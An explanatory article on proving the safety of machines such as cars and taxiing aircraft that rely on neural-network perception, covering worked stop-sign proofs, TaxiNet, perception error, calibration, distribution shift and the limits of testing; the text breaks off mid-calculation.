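# Verifying cyber-physical systems that contain black-box learning components

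## How a proof of safety covers a whole machine

A cyber-physical system is a machine in which software senses and controls a physical process. Examples include cars with automatic braking, aircraft autopilots, train control systems and surgical robots. A mistake in their software can make them move in the wrong way, which is why Fulton, Hunt and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of End-to-End Learning in Cyber-Physical Systems*, use the term for machines whose safety depends on how their software and moving parts interact. An engineer who studies only one of the two will miss ways the machine can cause an accident. Formal verification means proving mathematically, usually with a computer checking every step, that a system meets a stated requirement. Researchers have done this for adaptive cruise control, for proposed aircraft collision-avoidance protocols, for the European Train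 Control System and for quadcopters.

Many newer machines also contain a learned component, a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules. Often it is a neural network that processes camera images. The older proofs do not apply to such a machine without changes, and a research field now exists to study what engineers can show instead.

Engineers first choose the machine's state, the few physical quantities, such as position and speed, that are enough to predict how it will move. The controller is the software that reads the state and sends commands to the brakes, the engine or the steering. The machine moves, the sensors measure the new state, and the controller sends its next command, in a cycle called the closed loop. Each action changes what the sensors measure next, so a small error can fade over several cycles or grow until a car is off the road. A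 safety requirement is a statement about the physical outcome that must hold at every moment, for example that the car never passes the stop sign.

People often confuse end-to-end verification with end-to-end learning. End-to-end verification means showing that the whole closed loop, from sensor to physical outcome, meets a stated requirement. In end-to-end learning, engineers train one network to map sensor data directly to control commands, with no separate stage that works out where things are. Engineers can attempt end-to-end verification of a machine that contains no learning, such as the one in the first worked example.

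### The stop-sign proof

Fulton and colleagues use a toy model to show what a safety proof looks like. A car drives down a straight road towards a stop sign, with speed v and distance d left to the sign. Each time the controller runs, it either brakes at a fixed rate b or accelerates at a fixed rate A. It runs again after at most ε seconds, and until then the car keeps following the last command. The safety requirement is that d never drops below zero.

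Start with braking. Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues (2015), in *How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera*, derive the stopping distance step by step in a tutorial for KeYmaera, a program that helps people build such proofs and checks them. A car that brakes at rate b from speed v needs v/b seconds to stop. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/2b. It can therefore stop before the sign exactly when

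v² ≤ 2bd.

Take a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with brakes that deliver 6 m/s². It needs 400/12, or 33.3 metres.

Accelerating takes more care, because the controller cannot change its mind for up to ε seconds. Suppose it accelerates for the full interval. The car covers vε + Aε²/2 and comes out of the interval at the higher speed v + Aε, from which it must still be able to brake to a halt. Adding the distance it covers while accelerating to the new, longer stopping distance, and multiplying through by 2b, gives the condition under which the controller may accelerate:

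2bd ≥ v² + (A + b)(Aε² + 2εv).

With A = 2 m/s² and ε = 0.1 s, the car travels 2.01 metres during the interval, reaches 20.2 m/s and then needs 34.0 metres to stop, for a total of 36.0 metres. The formula gives the same total, since 400 + 8 × 4.02 is 432.16, and dividing by 2b = 12 gives 36.0.

Between 36.0 and 33.3 metres before the sign, the car is still safe but has to brake. At 35 metres it could stop with room to spare. If it accelerates for a tenth of a second instead, it has 33.0 metres left but needs 34.0 to stop, so it will run past the sign by about a metre even with the brakes fully on.

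A fixed safety margin added to the stopping distance can't replace the algebra, because, as Quesel and colleagues point out, no constant is large enough for every case the proof covers. The same car needs a margin of 2.7 metres at 20 m/s and 5.3 metres at 40 m/s. Leaving out the acceleration test altogether is worse, and KeYmaera can find a concrete journey on which the unguarded controller fails. In the one it generated for the tutorial, a car is 23 metres before the sign, travelling at 986 m/s with an acceleration of 38 m/s², and a tenth of a second later it is 75.79 metres beyond the sign. No car can travel that fast, but the model didn't rule it out. An engineer who sees a counterexample like this can go back and look for the missing condition.

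### Why one inequality covers every journey

A simulation checks one journey, but there are infinitely many, because the car can start at any distance and speed and the controller can brake and accelerate in any permitted order for any length of time. The proof covers them all with an invariant, a property that stays true through every cycle of the loop if it is true at the start. Here the invariant is the braking condition, v² ≤ 2bd.

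Quesel and colleagues give three conditions that a formula must meet to serve as an invariant in a proof. It must hold at the start, it must imply the requirement, and it must still hold after one pass through the loop from any state where it held before.

The stop-sign model passes the start check by assumption, because the proof covers only cars that begin far enough away to stop. The requirement follows from v² ≤ 2bd. A square is never negative, so 2bd is at least zero, and since b is positive, d is also at least zero, which means the car has not passed the sign.

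The remaining step is to show that each pass through the loop preserves the inequality, whether the controller brakes or accelerates. While the car brakes, v² and 2bd both fall by 2b for every metre it travels, so the gap between them stays the same. While the car accelerates, v² rises and 2bd shrinks, which narrows the gap. But the controller accelerates only after the longer test has passed, and that test is the invariant calculated one full interval ahead. If the interval ends early, the car has used less of its room. The inequality therefore holds when the controller next runs and, by induction, after any number of cycles.

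Fulton and colleagues write the model and the claim in six lines of differential dynamic logic, a notation that combines program steps with equations of motion, and KeYmaera X, the successor to KeYmaera, can check a proof of the claim. The six lines use symbols where the example above uses numbers, so the result holds for a lorry as well as for a sports car. The model always allows the controller to brake, and allows it to accelerate when the test passes. The proof doesn't depend on comfort or on whether the car reaches its destination, so it covers many different controllers. Fulton and colleagues note that even a learned controller can choose the commands, provided a check blocks it from accelerating wherever the inequality fails.

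### What the engineer supplied

The proof is short because an engineer did a lot of work before it began. The engineer decided that speed and distance were enough to describe the car and wrote down how they change, which is school physics for a car on a straight road. The engineer also gave the controller the value of d. In *KeYmaera X*, a set of lecture slides on the tool, Fulton (2017) promised strong evidence of safety on one condition: "But you need to provide the model."

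A safety proof can succeed because the model is wrong. Quesel and colleagues describe a cruise control that should never exceed a set speed, with equations of motion that let time pass only while the car is at or below that speed. The proof succeeds even if the controller does nothing but accelerate, because the equations make speeding impossible. The computer has checked every step correctly, but the result is worthless. Someone who knows cars has to notice that a real one would keep gaining speed, and then rewrite the equations to allow this.

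Engineers can use the same knowledge to handle ordinary uncertainty. Pinto (2023) lists its sources in a cyber-physical system: parts vary within manufacturing tolerances, electronic sensors add noise, models simplify the physical world, and hardware and software introduce failures and delays. Engineers can often put a bound on each of these and use it in the proof. If the brakes decelerate the car at between 5 and 7 m/s² depending on wear, the proof uses 5, and the stopping distance from 20 m/s becomes 40 metres. The car has to leave more room to stop, but the structure of the proof stays the same. Quesel and colleagues treat uneven braking this way, and handle disturbances from the road surface with a similar adjustment.

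*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) applies the method to Autoware, an open-source driving platform that people use on real roads. Ishii studied the part of the software that steers and accelerates the vehicle along a planned path. Its state is four numbers: two for position, one for heading and one for speed. Ishii proved in KeYmaera X that a simplified model of the vehicle stays close to its path and can reach the next target point at roughly the right speed. Because the real code is more complex than the model, Ishii then logged simulated drives on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo and checked whether the code met the conditions that the proof requires.

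Across 163 driving tasks in two simulators, the vehicle never missed a target on a stretch where those conditions held. With tolerances of 0.2 metres and 0.8 m/s, it met the conditions and reached the target on 84% of stretches in the simpler simulator and 77% in the more detailed one. On the remaining stretches, it started outside the permitted region or broke a condition on the way, so the theorem does not apply to them. The result concerns only the control stage of Autoware, which is production-style software. A separate perception stage turns raw sensor data into a position and a list of objects, and Ishii's proof does not cover it.

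Finding the proof used to take the most effort, and computers are taking over that work. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2026) connects the language model GPT-5 to KeYmaera X in a loop. The model proposes a proof, the prover reports where it fails, and the model summarises the failure and tries again. The loop proved all five case studies, none of which KeYmaera X's built-in automation had managed to prove. One of them, a cooling system for a nuclear plant, had reportedly taken a human expert three days. A mistake by the language model wastes time but cannot produce a false theorem, because the prover checks every attempt.

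The loop still starts from a finished model and a finished requirement. A year earlier, the same group studied the modelling step in *Can Large Language Models Autoformalize Kinematics?* (Kabra, Laurent and colleagues, 2025), which asked language models to write formal models for 20 hard undergraduate problems about moving objects. The best performer, OpenAI's o3, got 70% right, counting the best of five attempts at each problem. Most of the misses came from formal models too complicated for the automatic checker to judge. Stronger language models have appeared since, so both results probably understate what is possible now. But a textbook problem describes the objects and how they move, while a car on a real road comes with no such description, and a person or a system has to produce d.

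### The component that supplies the state

Fulton and colleagues note of their own example that the position of the stop sign is not an input in a real car. The software has to work it out from video, radar or laser scans, now usually with a learned component.

The literature also calls a black-box learning component a learning-enabled component. DARPA's *Assured Autonomy*, which describes a research programme at the US military's research agency, defines it broadly as a component whose behaviour depends on knowledge that it acquires and updates through learning. This includes networks that keep learning after delivery. According to DARPA, existing assurance methods assume that a system stops learning once it is in service. Most of the perception networks that researchers try to verify do stop learning, because the developer trains them and freezes their weights (the numbers that training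 adjusts) before installing them, but even these networks are difficult to verify.

People call these networks black boxes in two senses, one of which is that they have no access to the network's internals. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) uses "black-box access" when an analyst can only feed a network images and record its answers, and "white-box access" when the analyst can also read its internal values. A carmaker that buys its vision software from a supplier may well have only black-box access.

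"Black box" can also mean a component that engineers can inspect but not understand. *Verification challenges of autonomous systems*, a 2015 post on Foretellix's industry blog, notes that a neural network's knowledge is stored in numerical weights, which engineers can print out but which don't help them much. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) places such components at the far end of a scale. Engineers fully know the workings and parameters of a white-box part. A grey-box part has a known structure but some imprecise parameters, like the worn brakes above. An AI module is "fully black-box", and in practice engineers learn about it by recording its inputs and outputs.

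The difference matters in practice because a computer can do exact arithmetic on weights that no person understands, but not on weights that a supplier keeps secret. For a proof like the stop-sign one, though, both kinds of black box pose the same problem, because the engineer has no equation to write down for the part that supplies d.

### TaxiNet

Much of the research on this problem uses an experimental system that Boeing has been developing to keep an aeroplane on the centre line while it taxis. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) describes the system's camera, which sits on the right wing and faces forward. From each picture, a neural network called TaxiNet estimates the cross-track error, which is the distance in metres between the aircraft and the centre line, and the heading error, which is the angle in degrees between the direction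 the aircraft points and the direction of the line. A conventional controller turns the two estimates into a steering command, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes its next picture from a slightly different place.

The version of the network that Păsăreanu and colleagues analysed has 24 layers and takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels. Each pixel has three colour values, so the network has 216,000 inputs, and it has two outputs. The researchers' industrial partner supplied two safety limits for the system. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line, because beyond that it has left the taxiway. It must also point no more than 35 degrees away from the line, because beyond that it would be hard to steer back.

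The original papers give other figures under the same name. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (2020) describes a taxiing network with around 100 layers and more than two million adjustable parameters. Boeing also set a stricter target for tracking performance, 1.5 metres from the centre line. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) still uses the problem as a benchmark, but with a much smaller network called TinyTaxiNet, and counts the aircraft as unsafe at 10 metres.

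Apart from the camera and the network, the aircraft is about as simple as the car. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives the whole of its motion for a Cessna Caravan taxiing at 5 m/s. Write p for the cross-track error, θ for the heading error, φ for the steering angle, L for the distance between the front and rear wheels and Δt for a short time step. Then at each step

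p becomes p + vΔt sin θ, and θ becomes θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ.

The aircraft's sideways drift depends on its heading, and its rate of turn depends on the angle of its wheel. The steering law, φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ, counteracts any error. If the controller received the true p and θ, an engineer could look for an invariant much as in the stop sign example, in this case a region around the centre line that the aircraft never leaves once inside.

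The controller receives an estimated position, which depends not only on the true position but also on the paint on the taxiway, the time of day, the weather, the lens and the network's 24 layers. The proof would have to include all of these too. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) say such networks are hard to verify formally because they are black boxes and are sensitive to the environment and to distribution shift. Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers trained or tested a network on and the data it receives in use.

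Engineers can measure how much a brake varies and put the worst case into the proof, but they have no comparable way to determine how wrong the network may be on a new picture, and no small set of equations describes what it does with 216,000 numbers. They also can't use their knowledge of the physical system to check the network. Someone who understands cars can see that an acceleration test has to look one interval ahead, or that a cruise control model is wrong if it rules out speeding by definition, but experience with aircraft doesn't help anyone see such things in a list of weights.

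## Why a learned component has no short description

Safety proofs like the one for the stop sign depend on what engineers know before the machine moves. Fulton and colleagues list three assumptions. The first is that engineers have the state in symbolic form, as positions and speeds, at least to within some error bound. The second is that they know what the controlled vehicle and every agent around it might do in each state. The model may allow several actions, as the stop-sign model does, but it must include every action an agent could take. The third is that they know the physics well enough to predict how each action changes the quantities that matter for safety.

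A camera and a network break the assumption about the state, because the estimate they supply may be wrong by an unknown amount.

They also undermine the assumption about decisions. TaxiNet's steering law fits on one line, so engineers know what the aircraft will do for any estimated position. The proof must cover what it will do at any true position, which depends on the estimate the network produces there. Pedestrians and other drivers are also hard to predict, but that problem predates the use of learned components in cars. The network does not change the physics. A given wheel angle turns the aircraft at the same rate whatever supplied the position, and Fulton and colleagues suggest that 10 to 15 differential equations might describe how a car or a quadcopter moves.

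### Sixteen numbers or two million

A spring has a short description because its force is a constant times the distance it stretches. An engineer can hang one weight on it, work out the constant and predict how far a different weight will stretch it. A small electric motor needs about five constants: its resistance, its inductance, the torque it produces per ampere, the inertia of its rotor and its friction.

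The Kalman filter is a closer comparison because, like TaxiNet, it estimates a machine's state. This standard algorithm predicts the state from the previous estimate, then corrects the prediction with a new measurement. For a state of two numbers, with two measurements and one steering input, sixteen numbers define everything in the filter except its starting guess. Four describe how the state evolves, two describe how steering changes it, four describe how the measurements depend on it, and six describe the noise in the motion and the measurements. If the motion is linear and the noise behaves as described, the engineer can calculate, before the machine moves, how large the filter's errors will typically be.

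TaxiNet also estimates two quantities, but from 216,000 input numbers, and the larger version of the network has more than two million weights. Even if each input could only be on or off, there would be 2 to the power of 216,000 possible pictures, a number with about 65,000 digits. A verifier can cover a state of two numbers piece by piece, but it cannot do the same for all possible pictures. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, for example, divides the distances and speeds of a braking car into 10,000 cells and works through them.

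A large number of parameters suggests that a component has no short description, but prediction is a better test. Engineers can test any of their own components by writing down a formula, measuring its constants, and checking whether it predicts the output under conditions not used in the measurements. A spring passes this test unless it is overloaded. For a perception network, the only known formula is the network itself, which produces an output only when given an image.

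### Size, pictures and the missing specification

The size of the network explains only part of this difficulty. According to *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), verification tools are limited by either the number of neurons or the number of inputs that may vary. A faster computer or a smaller network helps with these limits. For example, existing tools can analyse TinyTaxiNet, which takes greyscale images of 8 by 16 pixels, or 128 numbers.

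Even with a smaller network, engineers can't prove anything about the closed loop unless they know which images the camera can produce from each position, and they have no formula for that set. Researchers who verify even TinyTaxiNet therefore replace the camera with a learned image generator. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) suggest in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* that for a car in rush-hour traffic, it may be impossible even to list the variables that matter. They warn that if an engineer allowed far more situations than can occur, to be safe, the verifier would report so many impossible failures that the results would be useless in practice.

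Very simple environments can be exceptions. *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes work in which engineers build a scene out of triangles and calculate exactly what an idealised camera would record from each position. The largest scenes had 800 triangle edges and took about an hour to analyse. This works because the engineers specified everything in the scene, whereas nobody has specified the tyre marks, puddles and worn paint on a real taxiway.

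Even if the network were small and engineers knew every picture it could receive, they would still have to define the right answer for each one. "Find the centre line" is clear to a person, but a condition written in terms of 216,000 colour values would have to cover lines that are worn, wet, half in shadow or crossed by other lines. Engineers who could write that condition would probably not need to train a network. Seshia and colleagues raise the same problem for a module that tells humans from other objects, and *VERIFAI* (2019), which presents a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems, calls writing such a specification "extremely difficult, if not impossible".

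Developers typically train these networks on labelled data without any formal requirements (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023, *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*). The labels give the right answer for every picture in the training set, but not for any other picture.

The requirement on the whole system is still short: the aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line. Seshia and colleagues therefore recommend specifying the system without insisting on an exact specification for the learned part. Mitra and colleagues add that nobody can realistically specify lane markings in pixels, but it is easy to require that the estimated distance from the lane's centre be within some bound of the true distance. (A perception contract is a more flexible requirement of this kind.) A network verifier can't check such a requirement by itself,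 because the true distance is not among the network's inputs.

### Why small pixel changes are a poor substitute for fog

A network verifier checks a network's behaviour over a set of inputs, and researchers have mostly used a ball around one picture. In its simplest form, the ball contains every picture in which no pixel differs from the original by more than a fixed radius. This set can be defined in one line and suits the mathematics, but it poorly represents changes in weather. Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026) object in *Testing Between the Test Cases* that a ball large enough to contain a night-time picture also contains pictures that no camera can form.

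In a made-up example, a taxiway's centre line has a brightness of 0.8 and the asphalt 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1, and dusk halves both. The line drops to 0.4, so the ball needs a radius of 0.4 to include the dusk picture. But that radius also allows the line to darken until it matches the asphalt while a strip of asphalt a metre away brightens to 0.8. The ball then includes a picture of a line in a different place, for which a good network should give a different answer. A proof that the answer barely changes across the ball will therefore fail for every network that can follow a line. With a radius of 0.01 the proof may well succeed, but it would cover faint speckle and not dusk.

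Ghalan and colleagues replaced the ball with a single dial. In CARLA, a driving simulator, they rendered the same view once in clear weather and once in fog, and blended the two:

x(λ) = x_clear + λ(x_fog − x_clear), with λ between 0 and 1.

The verifier then has one unknown number to handle instead of thousands of independent pixels. The first attempt used a standard fog formula, which had the advantage that its one free parameter is a physical quantity. It reproduced CARLA's fog fairly well, accounting for about 85% of the variation in the road area of the picture. But the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to CARLA's, so fog that looks right can still make the car steer wrongly.

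The blend is also only an approximation. Real fog hides distant objects before near ones as it thickens, so an even mix of clear and foggy pictures does not match any one density of fog. Ghalan and colleagues had to leave out rain because CARLA renders it with a random element that two fixed pictures can't represent.

### Four maps around the loop

Peper and colleagues write the closed loop as four equations, where s is the true state, o the observation (here a picture), ŝ the estimated state, u the command and s' the next state. The letter e stands for everything else that affects the picture, such as light and weather.

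| Equation | In the taxiing aircraft | What engineers know |
|---|---|---|
| o = g(s, e) | The camera takes a picture | No formula, and they do not observe most of e |
| ŝ = h(o) | The network estimates the two errors | At best the weights |
| u = π(ŝ) | The controller sets the steering angle | The whole rule, on one line |
| s' = f(s, u) | The aircraft moves | The equations of motion |

In the stop-sign proof, ŝ was simply s. The camera and the network replace that with ŝ = h(g(s, e)).

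Most methods engineers now use start from this combined map, which takes a position and heading and returns an estimated position and heading. The picture is huge, but it is only an intermediate step. The controller never receives it, so two networks that always give the same estimates are equally safe, however different their weights. Păsăreanu and colleagues use this to replace the camera and the network with a single model whose size does not depend on the number of weights. Engineers can also measure the combined map by comparing estimates with true positions, which are easy to obtain in a simulator and which Mitra and colleagues consider affordable to obtain in real trials with extra instruments.

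An engineer can use the combined map to work out how a perception error will affect the aircraft without inspecting the network's weights. Suppose low sun makes the network report every position one metre too far to the right. The controller steers until the estimated distance from the line is zero, which happens when the aircraft is one metre to the left of the line. The aircraft will taxi there for as long as the error lasts, well within the 8-metre limit. With an error of nine metres, it would steer off the taxiway.

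The combined map has few inputs only if it leaves out most of the conditions in e, such as the sun. Peper and colleagues treat g and h as fixed functions, so the same position in exactly the same conditions always gives the same estimate. But engineers do not observe all the conditions, so the estimates for one position look random to them. They could add the angle of the sun to the state, then the cloud cover, the dirt on the lens and the wetness of the paint, but they would have no way of knowing when the list was complete.

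### When one network does everything

End-to-end learning removes ŝ. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, write the loop as

s' = f(s, C(P(s))),

where P is the camera and C is the network. In the taxiing aircraft, Păsăreanu and colleagues could separate the controller and the motion, which they could analyse, from the camera and the network, which they could not. The true and estimated states formed the interface between the two halves. With an end-to-end network, the controller moves to the side that engineers can't analyse, and only the physics remains on the other.

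Engineers can still state which commands are safe in each true state, as in the stop-sign inequality. But they can no longer compare an estimate with the truth, and many steering commands may be acceptable at the same spot. If the car drifts, they can't easily tell whether the network misjudged the car's position or judged it correctly but steered badly.

Ghalan and colleagues, whose networks steer end to end, put the requirement on the steering command. Their simulated car has 0.668 metres to spare on each side of its lane. If a steering error Δδ lasts for T seconds at speed v, a car with wheelbase L drifts sideways by about

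v²T²Δδ / 2L.

Setting the drift equal to 0.668 metres gives a tolerable error of about 0.84 degrees at 20 miles per hour. The weak point in this calculation is T, the time before the car either corrects the error or leaves its lane because of it. No equation gives T, so its value was fitted to simulated highway driving and reused on a second road.

Geng and colleagues train a stand-in for the camera and judge it by whether the controller issues the same commands as it would with real pictures. Their stand-in produces one picture per state, which makes the calculation easier but removes e from the loop. *Stochastic World Models* criticises this choice because variation in the surroundings is what makes vision hard to verify. Geng and colleagues object to an older alternative, which varies the pictures using random numbers with no physical meaning, because it forces the verifier to consider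 far more pictures than the camera would ever produce. *Stochastic World Models* keeps the variation but ties it to physical quantities such as lighting, which seems better when engineers can name those quantities.

### Models that also take instructions

A vision-language-action model is a large neural network that takes in images and text and outputs actions for a robot or car. Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested one called Alpamayo R1, which has 10 billion parameters, in *Lost in Fog*. Alpamayo R1 outputs 64 points for the car to pass through over the next 6.4 seconds and a short written explanation, for example that the car ahead is braking.

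A change in the explanation is a useful warning that the planned path may have shifted, but the explanation can't replace ŝ, because it is a sentence and v² ≤ 2bd needs numbers. Across 1,996 driving scenes with added noise, fog or changes in brightness, the path shifted by 21.8 metres on average when the explanation changed and by 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. (Both figures combine the shifts of all 64 points, so a typical point moved by roughly 2.7 metres or 0.5 metres.) However, darkening the pictures changed 39% of the explanations while adding only 5 centimetres to the path's average error. The fog results also call for caution, because the fog came from a formula and Ghalan and colleagues had trouble with theirs.

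Some work in this area uses "verification" to mean something other than proof. *Pre-VLA* (2026) describes a checker that screens a model's proposed actions before the robot carries them out. The checker relies on a large network's internal values, so it is a learned component too.

Another option is to build a new interface next to the large network. Fulton and colleagues did this for the video game Road Runner with an algorithm called FOSSIL. A network learns to play from the screen, while separate software locates the car and the coyote by matching the screen against small template pictures. The software then blocks any move that would break a safety rule. This safeguard is only as reliable as the matching, which Fulton and colleagues have not proved to be robust.

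Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, verify a small network that takes no images as input. The network has two layers of 32 units and chooses the robot's action from simple sensor readings and a short list of numbers, each between −1 and 1, supplied by a large model. In their indoor robot, which uses a ready-made vision-language-action model, the small network receives 11 laser distances and 16 numbers from the large model. The safety requirement refers only to the distances and the action, and the verifier checks it for every value the 16 numbers could take. Where the check succeeds, even a hallucination in the large model can't make the robot choose a forbidden action.

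The check does not succeed everywhere, and it guarantees only with a chosen probability that no more than a chosen fraction of the approved region is unsafe. Outside that region, a second check during operation replaces unsafe actions. With both checks in place, Corsi and colleagues recorded no safety violations in any of their three simulated settings, and they moved the indoor policy to a physical robot without retraining it.

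Their method needs a sensor that measures the safety-relevant quantity directly. Laser distances are enough to keep a robot away from a wall, but they do not give the position of a painted centre line. To use the method, an aircraft like Boeing's would need to get its position from something other than the camera.

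## Why the component's uncertainty is hard to quantify

A laser rangefinder measures distance by timing a pulse of light. Its data sheet might state an error of up to 3 centimetres between −10 and 50 °C, and this error has a physical cause. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond and has to go out and back, so a timing error of 0.2 nanoseconds makes the distance wrong by 3 centimetres. An engineer who knows this can work out what will increase the error, such as heat that makes the device's clock drift, and can run the device at 60 °C to see how much margin it has. In the stop-sign proof, the engineer subtracts 3 centimetres from d to account for the error.

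A developer could report that a perception network's estimates of the distance to the centre line were off by 0.3 metres on average over 10,000 test pictures, but this average describes only those pictures. Nobody can trace the error to a physical part, such as a clock or a lens, so nobody can say what would double it. The error on the next picture could also be larger than the worst error in the test set.

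*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) draws much the same contrast between mechanical parts and ordinary software. An engineer can make a beam stronger than it needs to be and trust it under a normal load, because a tester can increase the load until something breaks. Software usually fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, and it has no comparable quantity for a tester to increase. The fog dial that Ghalan and colleagues built is an attempt to give a network such a quantity.

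### Chance and ignorance

Bensalem and colleagues define the error rate of a classifier, a network that sorts pictures into classes, with the help of an operational profile. This is a function O that gives the probability of meeting each picture x in use. The error rate is then

the sum of O(x) over every picture x that the network gets wrong.

The randomness comes from which image the network receives next, not from the network itself. Engineers have no formula for O or for the camera.

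Bensalem and colleagues divide the error into a part that no network could avoid and a part that a better network could remove. The unavoidable part comes from aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness or ambiguity in the data. For example, a dark shape in distant rain may be a dog or a bin bag, and two people may label it differently. The removable part comes from epistemic uncertainty, or lack of knowledge, which arises when the network's design can't express the best rule or training did not find it.

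According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), training images may not cover all the conditions of use, the people labelling them make mistakes, and training favours common cases over rare ones. A network can also rely on incidental features of the images. One that distinguished bears from dogs relied heavily on snow in the background.

The two kinds of uncertainty call for different remedies. If a car can't identify an object 100 metres ahead because the picture has too little detail, it should slow down and move closer, as the National Academies suggest. If it misidentifies a tram because its training pictures included none, moving closer may not help, but new training pictures probably will. An engineer often can't tell from a single wrong answer which kind of uncertainty caused it.

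### Why a confidence score is not an error rate

Many classifiers attach a percentage to each answer, but "98% pedestrian" does not necessarily mean a 2% chance of error. The percentage comes from a formula that turns the network's raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 100%. With two classes and raw scores of 2 and 0, the formula gives the higher-scoring class e²/(e² + 1), or 88%. A second network that produces exactly twice those raw scores on every picture would give that class 98%, but it would make exactly the same mistakes because it always picks the same class as the first network.

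A score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that 90% of the answers given with 90% confidence are correct. Developers check this on pictures they did not use for training, and can often improve poor calibration by dividing all the raw scores by one well-chosen constant.

Calibration still describes an average. Suppose a network gives 1,000 answers with 90% confidence, 900 in sunshine and 100 in fog, and gets 855 right in sunshine and 45 right in fog. It is right 900 times in total, so its confidence score is perfectly calibrated, yet in fog it is wrong 55% of the time. Conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out data to compute an error bound that holds with a chosen probability, has the same limitation.

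The percentages also cover only the classes the developers thought of. If a network's only classes are cars, lorries and pedestrians, its percentages for those three must add up to 100% even when the picture shows a horse-drawn cart.

### When test conditions don't match the road

Fog in that example is a hidden condition because it changes the error rate but doesn't appear in the score. If engineers record a condition, they can report a separate error rate for each of its values, as researchers have done with TaxiNet in bright and dark light. But splitting the data this way soon leaves too little for each rate. Ten conditions that are each present or absent combine in 1,024 ways, so 10,000 test pictures would provide fewer than ten per combination on average. Engineers also can't record conditions they haven't thought of, such as the snow behind the bears.

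Distribution shift makes a measured error rate less useful even if the measurement was sound. The National Academies give three causes. A system may enter conditions that its training data barely covered, it may have learned from simulated images that differ from real ones, or cases that were rare in training may become common. The last cause changes the overall error rate even though the component handles each case as well as before. Suppose a car's detector misses 0.1% of pedestrians by day and 5% at night. If a tenth of its encounters with pedestrians happen at night, it misses 0.59% overall. If the same car moves to a night-time taxi service and half of the encounters happen at night, the detector misses 2.55%.

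Littlewood and Strigini warned that the reliability of ordinary software can differ greatly from one user's site to another. They knew of no way to measure how demanding an environment is, and so no way to convert a failure rate measured at one site into a rate for another.

In a closed loop, the machine's own actions also affect which pictures the network receives. Suppose the developers of a taxiing network collect their pictures while a skilled pilot keeps within a metre of the centre line. The network does well on held-out pictures from the same trips. In use, a few seconds of glare cause the aircraft to veer 3 metres off the line, where no pictures were collected. There the network wrongly estimates that the aircraft is on the line and pointing along it, so the controller straightens the wheel. If the aircraft is then travelling at 5 m/s and pointing 5 degrees away from the line, it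 moves outwards at 0.44 m/s and crosses the 8-metre limit after about 11 seconds.

No test on the recorded pictures could have revealed this, because none of them showed the view from 3 metres out. Retuning the steering can also change the network's error rate without changing its weights, because the aircraft then takes a different path and the network receives different pictures. Feedback can also help, because a steering law that corrects small deviations keeps the aircraft where the network works well. Whether feedback helps or harms depends on the whole loop, so it can't be determined by testing the network alone.

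### Misses that come in runs

A single missed frame rarely matters to a car whose camera takes ten pictures a second, but ten consecutive misses can. Suppose the car from the stop-sign example, travelling at 20 m/s, should first detect the sign from 50 metres away. Ten misses delay detection by one second, during which the car travels 20 metres. It then has 30 metres left but needs 33.3 to stop.

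If a detector misses 1 frame in 100 and each miss is independent of the others, the probability of missing ten frames in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. A car that met a new stop sign every second would miss one for ten straight frames about once in 3 trillion years.

Another detector might read 99 signs in 100 perfectly and never recognise the hundredth, perhaps because low sun is shining into the camera. It also misses 1 frame in 100, so a test that counts frames gives it the same score. But for any given sign, the probability that it misses ten frames in a row is 10⁻².

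Real detectors fall between these extremes. Suppose the probability of a miss depends only on the previous frame, and let q be the probability that a miss is followed by another. The probability of ten misses in a row is then 0.01 × q⁹, which is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ for q = 0.5 and 4 × 10⁻³ for q = 0.9. Even the smaller value is about 2,000 trillion times the probability for independent misses. There is good reason to expect a high q, because successive frames show almost the same scene in the same light.

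Filters such as the Kalman filter have the same problem. Averaging ten measurements reduces the typical error to about a third if their errors are independent, but doesn't reduce it at all if the errors are identical.

How much a second and a third detector would help depends on whether the detectors' errors are independent. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated the effect for three separately written programs that vote once a second. If each is wrong once in a million runs and their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are wrong together is about 10⁻⁸ per hour. Without independence, it could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² per hour.

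Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this can happen even when the programmers never influence one another, because some inputs are harder than others. If one version fails on an input, another is more likely to fail on it too. Similarly, a sign half covered in snow is hard for every image-recognition network, and networks trained on the same pictures also share the same gaps.

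### How much testing would be enough

If engineers can't derive the error rate, they can try to measure it by running the system until they have seen enough. Suppose it comes through n independent trials without a failure. If the true probability of failure is p, a clean run of that length has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run would happen only one time in twenty:

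(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

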